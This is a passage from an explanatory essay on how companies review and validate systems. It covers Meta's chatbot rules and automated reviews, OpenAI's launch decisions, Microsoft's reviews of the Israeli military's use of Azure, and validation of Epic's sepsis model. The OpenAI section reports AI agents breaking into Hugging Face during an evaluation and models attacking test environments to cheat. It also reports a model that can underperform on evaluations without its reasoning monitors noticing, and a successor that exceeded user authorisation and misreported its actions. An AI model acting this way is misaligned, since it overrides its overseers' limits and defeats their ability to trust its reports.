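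Meta's failure needs a different remedy from OpenAI's. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI could add a test of whether its models followed that rule. A test based on Meta's document would have passed a chatbot that flirted with a child. Meta had to change the rule itself, and it did so only after someone outside the departments that had approved it saw it. In late August 2025, when the chatbots were already in use, Meta said it would train them to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026 it announced that it was suspending teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

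### Automating the reviews at Meta

In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported that, according to internal documents, Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, people had done almost all of these reviews, which consider whether a new feature could violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission has required Meta to review the privacy effects of product updates since 2012, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*.

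Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision" listing the risks the AI has identified and the requirements the team must meet before launch. Meta said the change would streamline decisions, that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments*, a summary of the NPR report, adds that the plans included sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Both descriptions could be accurate, since many changes to a children's feature are trivial.

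There are good arguments for some automation. Large companies make far more changes than people can examine closely, and a reviewer who has to approve hundreds of minor changes may pay less attention to a major one. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will have to rely more on AI, because people can review only so much. Harbath added that people would still have to check the AI systems.

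Other former staff were more critical. One former executive said Meta was "creating higher risks" if the process meant more products launched faster with less scrutiny. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. Krieger also said some of Meta's earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

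Krieger's objection is the most serious, because it concerns the information the system receives. A team that does not realise its feature will affect children will not mention them on the form, and the change may then be approved as low-risk without human review. The GPT-4o update shows how this could happen even to a well-intentioned team. OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle", and would probably have described it that way in an honest questionnaire. Meta could measure the problem by having people review a random sample of the automated approvals and publishing how often they disagreed.

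Automation also would not have corrected the chatbot rules. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, by the privacy group EPIC, argues that AI reviewers cannot overcome flawed company policies. An automated reviewer that applied Meta's standards correctly would have approved the flirting. A human reviewer could at least have objected to the rule, although the people who approved the document apparently did not object effectively.

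According to NPR, Meta told employees about the new process soon after it ended its fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech. In October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews. Meta had published a separate framework for its most capable models that February. The framework made a serious risk of cyberattacks or of chemical and biological weapons a reason to withhold a model, but it was not designed to catch problems like the chatbots' conversations with children.

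### Delays and a cancelled release at OpenAI

OpenAI has held back several models since the GPT-4o update. In July 2025 it postponed its first open-weight model in years, one that anyone could download and run. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the delay was for "additional safety tests". OpenAI could not have withdrawn this model as it withdrew the GPT-4o update, because people would already have copies. It released the model in August.

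A larger delay followed a year later, in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because internal evaluations suggested that it might be "Critical" in cybersecurity. This is one of the levels of dangerous capability at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this could be the first time that a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

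The launch review was only one cause of the delay. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the company paused some of its training for two weeks to make the process more secure. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back some larger training runs until it had set stricter safety requirements, and restarted a major one on 28 August. OpenAI concluded that Astra was indeed Critical but that the new safeguards were sufficient, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

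OpenAI's published results favoured the release. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of them and Astra in none. OpenAI also described new internal steps, including an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model keeps to what its developers intend and can stop the model before staff use it. Checking models at that stage matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, before any public launch of the models involved.

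The clean result in the cheating test is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of bad behaviour. When testers pushed Astra to evade those monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the limitations section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in the institute's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

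On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026). One tested whether it stayed within the scope of what users had authorised, and the other tested how it reported its actions.

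This is the best evidence that OpenAI's launch reviews have changed since GPT-4o. In April 2025 the company mostly used its tests for deception to track progress, but in September 2026 deceptive behaviour was part of the reason it stopped a launch. The decision had drawbacks for OpenAI, since it came the day before the company's annual event for developers, and some users said they would switch to its rival Anthropic. But OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny over its agents, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from the rules it adopted in 2025. GPT-6.1 Astra was also an easier case, because it had failed tests that measured the fault directly, whereas the only warning about GPT-4o was the testers' unease. OpenAI has not yet publicly described a launch that it stopped on testers' judgement despite good quantitative results.

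Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for scrapping the model but objected that the decision was a private company's to make. OpenAI's competitors might release a similar model, and OpenAI itself might decide differently next time. One reader replied that only the company that built a model can decide not to release it. That is true of withholding a model, but Jackson was mainly worried that a company would want to release a dangerous one and no one would have the authority to stop it.

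### David Robinson's resignation

Five days after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He argued that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care, and that advanced AI needs safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

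Robinson mainly objected to what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay's argument that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which become larger as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds back models when necessary.

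The company had just cancelled a major release and had paused training in the summer, which supports its reply at least in part. But Robinson could still be right that the staff had too little time between launches to do the work well. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim. Robinson was in a good position to know, having worked on the safety reports that the public relies on, but is only one former employee, and others at the company may see it differently.

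The GPT-4o update illustrates the arguments for and against iterative deployment. The process worked roughly as OpenAI intended, since staff noticed the fault within days, restored the old version and added a test. OpenAI wrote at the time that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real-world use helps to reveal subtle problems. Many people would accept this approach for a fault in tone that the company can reverse in a day, although someone who had stopped taking their medication on the model's advice might not. It is much harder to accept for a model that can break into well-protected systems, because restoring the previous version would not undo an attack.

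## Microsoft's outside reviews of the Israeli military's use of its cloud

In 2025 Microsoft had to find out how a customer, Israel's Ministry of Defense, was using its cloud platform, Azure. This was harder than the reviews OpenAI and Meta did of their own products, which they could test at any time. The ministry bought storage, computing power and AI services such as translation on Azure. News reports had described how heavily the Israeli military relied on the platform during the war in Gaza, and some Microsoft employees were protesting against the contracts.

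In May 2025 Microsoft announced the results of an internal review, for which an outside firm had done additional fact-finding. After interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, Microsoft (2025) reported "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It also found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service or AI code of conduct. Microsoft has never named the outside firm but later said it was a law firm.

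Microsoft published some of the review's limits in the same statement. It wrote that it "does not have visibility into how customers use our software on their own servers". It also could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. Microsoft did not mention in the statement what the reviewers could see of the ministry's files on Azure. A reader could easily have assumed that the reviewers had looked at those files, since they were on Microsoft's own machines.

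### The recordings in the Netherlands

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents. The unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Several sources said the goal of the new project was to store "a million calls an hour".

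The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft. Three intelligence sources said the unit's cloud archive had helped plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

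Microsoft replied that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity. It said it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians on its services, "including through the external review it commissioned". If the review was honest, this is some evidence that Microsoft's headquarters did not know about the recordings, but much weaker evidence that there were none. The Israeli military said that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that it sold the ministry cloud services.

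### The second review

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. It was to examine a much more specific question than the first review had: whether the unit was using Azure to store calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians, which Microsoft's terms prohibit.

Six weeks later, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including evidence of the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services. Covington finished its work later, and Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says the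 factual findings did not change.

Smith did not mention airstrikes or say that Microsoft had confirmed that the recordings existed. *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (Associated Press, 2025) went further, reporting that the review had found that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Microsoft may have been blunter in private. Sources quoted in *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) said the company told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service.

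Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings by then. JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* cites the Guardian's report that the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands soon after the first article, reportedly to Amazon Web Services. Microsoft's summary also refers to reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor. The decision ended Microsoft's part in storing the calls, but there is little reason to think it ended the surveillance.

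### Why the first review missed the evidence

The second review was done without access to the ministry's files. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not open customers' content in this type of investigation, and that the reviewers relied on the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Many of these records must already have existed in May, since the storage project dated from 2022, so the first reviewers could presumably have found the same evidence without opening any recordings.

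One likely reason they did not is that they had no specific allegation to follow. The Guardian and its partners had named a unit, a country and a type of file. A reviewer with those details can go straight to the storage bills, but one asked whether Azure has harmed anyone in Gaza must first decide which of dozens of army units' accounts to examine. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and acknowledged that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access.

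The other likely reason is that the first reviewers depended on what employees told them. According to Arab News, the May finding is understood to have rested on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel. *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that senior executives worried that some of these employees had concealed what they knew about Unit 8200 when the reviewers questioned them.

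Managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary might have been able to conceal the surveillance without lying. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the military was not supposed to tell them exactly what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". A manager who had guessed could still truthfully say that nobody had told them about any surveillance. Some employees may also have held Israeli security clearances that limited what they could tell an American head office. Microsoft has since said it will look more closely at how it manages such clearances in certain countries.

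In May 2026 Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left the company. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* reported that investigators had examined whether staff in Israel had fully informed the company's leadership about the military's use of Azure. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) adds that several other managers also left and that Microsoft France temporarily took over running the Israeli subsidiary. Microsoft did not mention the departures in its final summary and has not publicly accused anyone of misleading the first review. The departures do not prove that staff concealed information, although they are consistent with it.

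### How much "no evidence" is worth

As with the swimming pool's law firm, a report of "no evidence" should reduce suspicion only to the extent that the reviewers would have found evidence if there had been any. If *p* is the probability of a breach before the review, *d* is the chance that the reviewers would detect a real one, and they never accuse an innocent customer, the probability after a clean report is

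*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

A clean report is weaker evidence of compliance when staff keep quiet, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 30% of a cloud company's customers are breaking its terms, and reviewers have a 50% chance of learning about a breach from interviews and, independently, a 40% chance of learning about it from documents. They miss a breach only if both methods fail, which happens 30% of the time, so a clean report lowers the probability of a breach from 30% to about 11%. If employees who know about the breach don't mention it, the interviews might have only a 5% chance of revealing it. The reviewers would then miss 57% of breaches, and a clean report would lower the probability only to about 20%.

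Interviewing more people from the same office would not help much, because they may all have the same reason to keep quiet. That reason is strongest when there is something to hide. Reviewers who judge their interviews by how frank people were about harmless matters will therefore overestimate their chance of hearing about serious ones.

Microsoft's statement in May 2025 made two claims that deserved very different amounts of trust. Business records could at least contradict the claim that the ministry had kept to the terms of service, and they later did. The claim about harm was much harder to check. To find out whether a recorded call had helped someone choose a target, reviewers would have needed to see the files or the military's planning. They had no access to the planning and probably none to the files. To use invented numbers, if the probability of such harm was 30% before the review,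 and reviewers had a 5% chance of finding evidence of it if it had occurred, then finding none would lower the probability to about 29%.

The second review did little to settle the question of harm. Microsoft has not said whether Covington found anything about airstrikes, so that allegation still rests on the reporters' sources. The review does show that limited access weakens a clean result more than an unfavourable one. Once an investigator has found a large storage bill in the Netherlands, the records that stayed closed matter less. The bill still can't show what was in the files, since an army might have innocent reasons to store a lot of data.

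### Whose privacy

Microsoft has a serious reason for not opening the files. Hospitals, banks and newspapers keep confidential material on cloud platforms, and they would have reason to leave a provider that searched a customer's files whenever someone accused that customer of misuse. Smith wrote to employees that the business depends on customers' trust that their data is private.

However, this rule protects the customer, and the people with the most at stake were the Palestinians whose calls were allegedly in the files. They had not agreed to Microsoft's terms or to the recording. Microsoft says two principles guided the investigation, both based on privacy as a fundamental right: it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not open its customers' content. Because of the second principle, Microsoft could not fully check whether the customer had used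 its technology for such surveillance.

One way around the problem is to ask the customer for proof. Microsoft did this to some extent when it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was within the terms. It could also require military customers to agree in advance to limited inspections of their files if a credible allegation arises. An intelligence agency would probably refuse and use another provider. Microsoft would then lose the business but no longer have to vouch for uses it could not see.

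Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups also questioned the scope of the review in a letter to Microsoft the day after Smith's announcement (Human Rights Watch, *Israel/Palestine*, 2025). They called the decision a positive step but asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with the Israeli military and other government bodies. Human Rights Watch argued that years of reports on Israeli surveillance had already given the company ample reason to investigate.

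Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that on 7 December 2026 two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Al Munasseq, an app through which Palestinians must request Israeli permits to work, get medical care or visit family. The groups say internal Microsoft records show that the company's Dutch servers run some of the app's core functions. This is one of the uses that Covington's terms left out. Covington was reviewing phone recordings held by Unit 8200 and had no reason to examine a permit app, so its findings are not evidence for or against the complaint. A regulator may be able to demand information that a law firm working for Microsoft would not ask for.

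### Reviews that a company commissions on itself

Microsoft chose the outside firms for both reviews, decided what they would investigate and wrote the public accounts of their findings. It has not published either firm's report. In August 2025 it promised to share the factual findings of the second review once it was complete. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) says that legal and human rights groups are still asking for a full report. Even if Microsoft's summary contains the findings, outsiders cannot check what it leaves out.

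The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid, which organises Microsoft workers against the contracts, goes further and calls the investigation a sham (HG, 2026, *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation*). That seems too strong for the second review, because its findings went against Microsoft's commercial interests. Internal documents from 2023 had estimated that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. The firm Microsoft hired still found evidence against the customer, and Microsoft acted on it before the review ended.

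But by the second review, journalists had the leaked documents, and another clean report would have been hard to believe and risky to publish. A commissioned review is better tested when outsiders have less evidence of their own, which was closer to the situation for the May review. Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* describes the May review as a preliminary one that "cleared" the company until the Guardian's investigation forced a deeper one. Concern about reviewers' dependence on the companies that hire them is one reason for rules on who may select and pay an auditor.

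After the factual review, Covington suggested improvements to Microsoft's procedures. The June 2026 summary lists five areas of work, which combine Covington's suggestions with Microsoft's own ideas, so readers cannot tell whether the company rejected any of the firm's advice. Microsoft is changing how it reviews national security work before signing a contract, and will examine its oversight of security clearances outside the United States. It will also periodically review its acceptable use policies as circumstances change, and give employees more guidance on them. Fifth, it has opened a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

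The reporting channel and the contract reviews address the most likely causes of the failure in May. An engineer in Israel who guessed what the audio files were could now report that suspicion without going through a local manager, and a reviewer could ask what the files are for before the military uploads them. Both measures still depend on someone being willing to come forward or to answer. None of the five changes would let Microsoft check a customer's answer against the files.

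### The AnyVision review

Covington had investigated a similar allegation for Microsoft once before. In June 2019, Microsoft's venture capital fund, M12, took part in a $74 million investment in AnyVision, an Israeli face-recognition company. In October, NBC News reported that AnyVision's technology powered a secret military project to monitor Palestinians in the West Bank. A team led by Eric Holder, a former US attorney general and a lawyer at Covington, then examined whether AnyVision was complying with Microsoft's principles, which forbid using face recognition for mass surveillance.

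Holder's team had better access in some ways than the 2025 reviewers. Biometric Update's *AnyVision facial biometrics not powering mass surveillance in West Bank* says the team interviewed employees and third parties, read company records and technical specifications, watched product demonstrations and visited AnyVision's premises. AnyVision was also much smaller than Microsoft, so there was less to search. But Covington acknowledged that legal restrictions on disclosing sensitive information had limited the review, as quoted in NBC News Clone's *Microsoft sells stake in Israeli facial recognition company*, a rewritten copy of an NBC report. The alleged project was classified, so these restrictions may have covered the most important evidence.

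M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020) reports two conclusions of different strength from the review. The weaker one, that Covington "could not substantiate a breach" of the principles, describes only what the lawyers found. The stronger one is that the available evidence "demonstrated" that AnyVision's technology did not power the alleged programme and never had. Invoices and specifications could support this second conclusion if they accounted for everything AnyVision had sold. Covington did confirm that the technology was in use at checkpoints between Israel and the West Bank, which AnyVision had not denied.

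Microsoft sold its stake despite the favourable finding. *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial-recognition startup* (O'Brien, 2020) reported that it also stopped making minority investments in any company that sells face recognition. Microsoft explained that a minority investor usually has too little oversight or control over how such a company uses its technology. The finding could not solve that problem, because it covered AnyVision's conduct up to March 2020 and Microsoft would have had little power over what the company did next.

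Microsoft said in 2020 that it would focus instead on commercial relationships, which gave it more oversight and control over sensitive technology. When the ministry's use of Azure came into question five years later, Microsoft did have more control, since it could switch off a service within weeks. But its oversight was not much better, since it learned about the recordings from a newspaper.

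## Hospital AI: the Epic sepsis model and clinical validation

Microsoft's reviewers could not examine the most important files. Hospitals can check an AI system more easily because they keep detailed records of what happened to each patient and can compare the system's predictions with them. But hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's model for predicting sepsis, which can kill quickly, before any independent researchers had published such a comparison.

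Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. It accounts for about a third of hospital deaths in the US, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of American patients, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model reads each inpatient's record every 15 or 20 minutes and produces a score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, staff get an alert.

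### The stages of clinical validation

Developers usually begin by building a model on old patient records and testing it on other records they set aside. This is inexpensive, puts no patient at risk, and shows whether the records contain a pattern worth pursuing. But the test patients had the same doctors as the patients used to build the model, and the developer decides what counts as a correct prediction.

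External validation, on patients from another hospital or a later period, often shows that the pattern a model learned holds only in part. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which Epic's model did worse at the hospitals with the most patients to protect, those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

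In a *silent trial*, the model runs on current patients but staff do not see its scores. Testing on old records can make a model look faster than it is. For example, a blood result may be recorded under the time a nurse drew the sample, although the laboratory reported it an hour later. A silent trial exposes such delays and shows how many alerts an ordinary shift would bring. Because staff do not see the scores, the scores cannot influence the diagnoses that researchers use to judge the model.

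Even a good silent trial cannot show whether patients would benefit from the alerts. To test that, researchers compare patients whose clinicians receive the alerts with similar patients whose clinicians do not, ideally assigning them at random, and count deaths, complications or days in hospital. The benefit depends on more than accuracy, because clinicians may ignore an accurate model or have already started treatment, and a mediocre model might still help if it sends someone to a bedside who would not otherwise have gone.

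### The Michigan study

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study in JAMA Internal Medicine that they described as the first independent validation of Epic's model. They analysed the records of about 38,500 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the university's hospital system, from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 6.6%.

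The study's main measure was the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. The Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's internal documents and earlier studies with its customers had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

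The AUC covers every possible threshold, but a hospital has to pick one, and Michigan Medicine had chosen a score of 6. At that threshold, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis (its *sensitivity*) and did not flag 83% of patients without sepsis (its *specificity*).

A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is that this patient has sepsis. That probability is the *positive predictive value*, and it also depends on how common sepsis is, or its *prevalence*:

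predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)].

In 1,000 hospital stays at Michigan, about 66 patients would have sepsis, and the model would flag 22 of them. It would also flag 17% of the other 934, or about 159. Only 22 of the 181 alerts (12%) would be right, so staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. On a ward where 30% of patients had sepsis, 45% of alerts from a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right.

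Low prevalence can also make a weak model look good. At Michigan, 95% of patients for whom the model raised no alert were free of sepsis, but so were more than 93% of all patients, so the absence of an alert added very little information.

Much of the gap between Epic's AUC and Michigan's came from their different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The mistake was in the specification, as with the pool's ten-second alarm. Epic had built a model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, while hospitals wanted help with the cases that doctors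 were slow to recognise.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one to reduce false positives. It also rejected the complaint that the model was secret, saying customers could see the formula, the inputs and the accuracy figures.

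Epic was right that different staff need different thresholds, but the threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have missed even more septic patients than the two-thirds the model missed at 6, and changing the threshold could not have raised the AUC.

The company had a better argument about the patients whom doctors were slow to treat. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes its statement that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". The model flagged these patients, who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly. The Michigan researchers wrote that the model identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom a clinician had missed, but 183 is 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis, so the model must have identified a larger share of the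 missed patients.

The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or about 38 for each of those 183 patients. At five minutes per check, staff would need about three hours to find each patient, which many hospitals would consider worthwhile. However, this calculation favours the model because it counts only one alert per stay and assumes that a doctor who has just seen 37 unhelpful alerts will act on the next one.

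In April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan paused the Epic sepsis model's alerts because nurses reported getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, so an alert threshold that suited the hospital in 2019 might not have suited it a few months later.

### Whether the alerts came early enough

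An alert is most useful before a clinician suspects sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how well Epic's original model predicted sepsis that early, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which can show that organs are short of oxygen) as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, discarding more of the later predictions each time.

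| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians ordered tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looked excellent when evaluated on predictions from the whole hospital stay, but it did no better than chance on the predictions that could have given a doctor new information. Its positive predictive value on those was 5%, about what a hospital would get by choosing patients at random.

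The researchers use the term *label leakage* for the problem that the model's inputs contain information about the outcome it is supposed to predict. The original model used antibiotics as an input, and in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. A patient's score could therefore rise because a doctor was already worried. A hospital that tested the model on complete stays could accurately report an AUC of 0.87 even if the model gave its doctors no new information.

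Part of the drop occurred because any model has less information early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further. An order is also an imperfect sign of suspicion, because some doctors request a lactate test for patients they are only slightly worried about. The analysis may therefore have somewhat understated the model's performance, and it covered a single medical centre. Still, a model that was useful before treatment should have performed better than chance.

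### The second version

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic replaced its earlier definition of sepsis with the international consensus definition, known as Sepsis-3. The new model can also learn from each hospital's own past patients, so it need not rely on patterns from other hospitals.

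*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of the two versions. The study covered 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, where the new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version's AUC on the same patients was between 0.65 and 0.84.

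The new version also did much better on the test its predecessor had failed, which counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Across the four sites, the typical correct alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first such order.

False positives remained common. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the predictive value was between 13% and 26%. Michigan had the lowest figure, barely above the 12% of 2021. The new version's sensitivity there was much higher, at the same specificity of 83%, but only 4.1% of the patients in the newer data had sepsis. If sepsis had been as common as in the 2021 study, the predictive value would have been about 20%. (The two studies also defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough.)

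The sites needed different thresholds to catch the same share of cases, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied Emory's setting without testing it could miss many more patients than it expected. The model also cannot give reliable scores in the first hour unless a basic blood count is available. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then, who made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so the AUC of 0.82 does not measure how well the system protects them.

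Once the model was live, an alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert could help cause the patient to be counted as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the model went live, which suggests that this effect was small. The definition also leaves out people with sepsis whom nobody treated, the patients who most needed an alert.

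Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, avoided the first of these problems by running a silent trial before deciding whether to use the new version. For more than five months in 2024, the model scored every adult patient without clinicians seeing the results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 over 198,494 visits. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alerts, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and typically gave 3.4 hours' warning. It also flagged about a fifth of all visits, and only 11% of those involved sepsis.

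The AUC of 0.89 partly reflects who was in the study. Two-thirds of the visits were by people who came to the emergency department and went home, and most of them would be easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The overall AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis, and was 0.94 and 0.85 under two other standard definitions.

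Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly when they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. This holds under Sepsis-3 for predictions made before blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test. That is still far better than the original model's 0.47, although the two studies used different definitions of sepsis and different patients.

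Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of its sepsis model and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Evidence about patients' health

Neither study of the new version measured whether it saved lives, and a trial to find out would have to be very large. About 10% of the patients with sepsis in the four health systems died in hospital. If the alerts reduced that to 9%, a trial would need about 27,000 patients with sepsis, compared with the 7,401 in Wong and colleagues' study, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

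Some weaker evidence supports the original version. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which patients with sepsis had 44% lower odds of dying after their hospital introduced alerts. They warn that staff looking harder for sepsis may have diagnosed more of the mild cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone.

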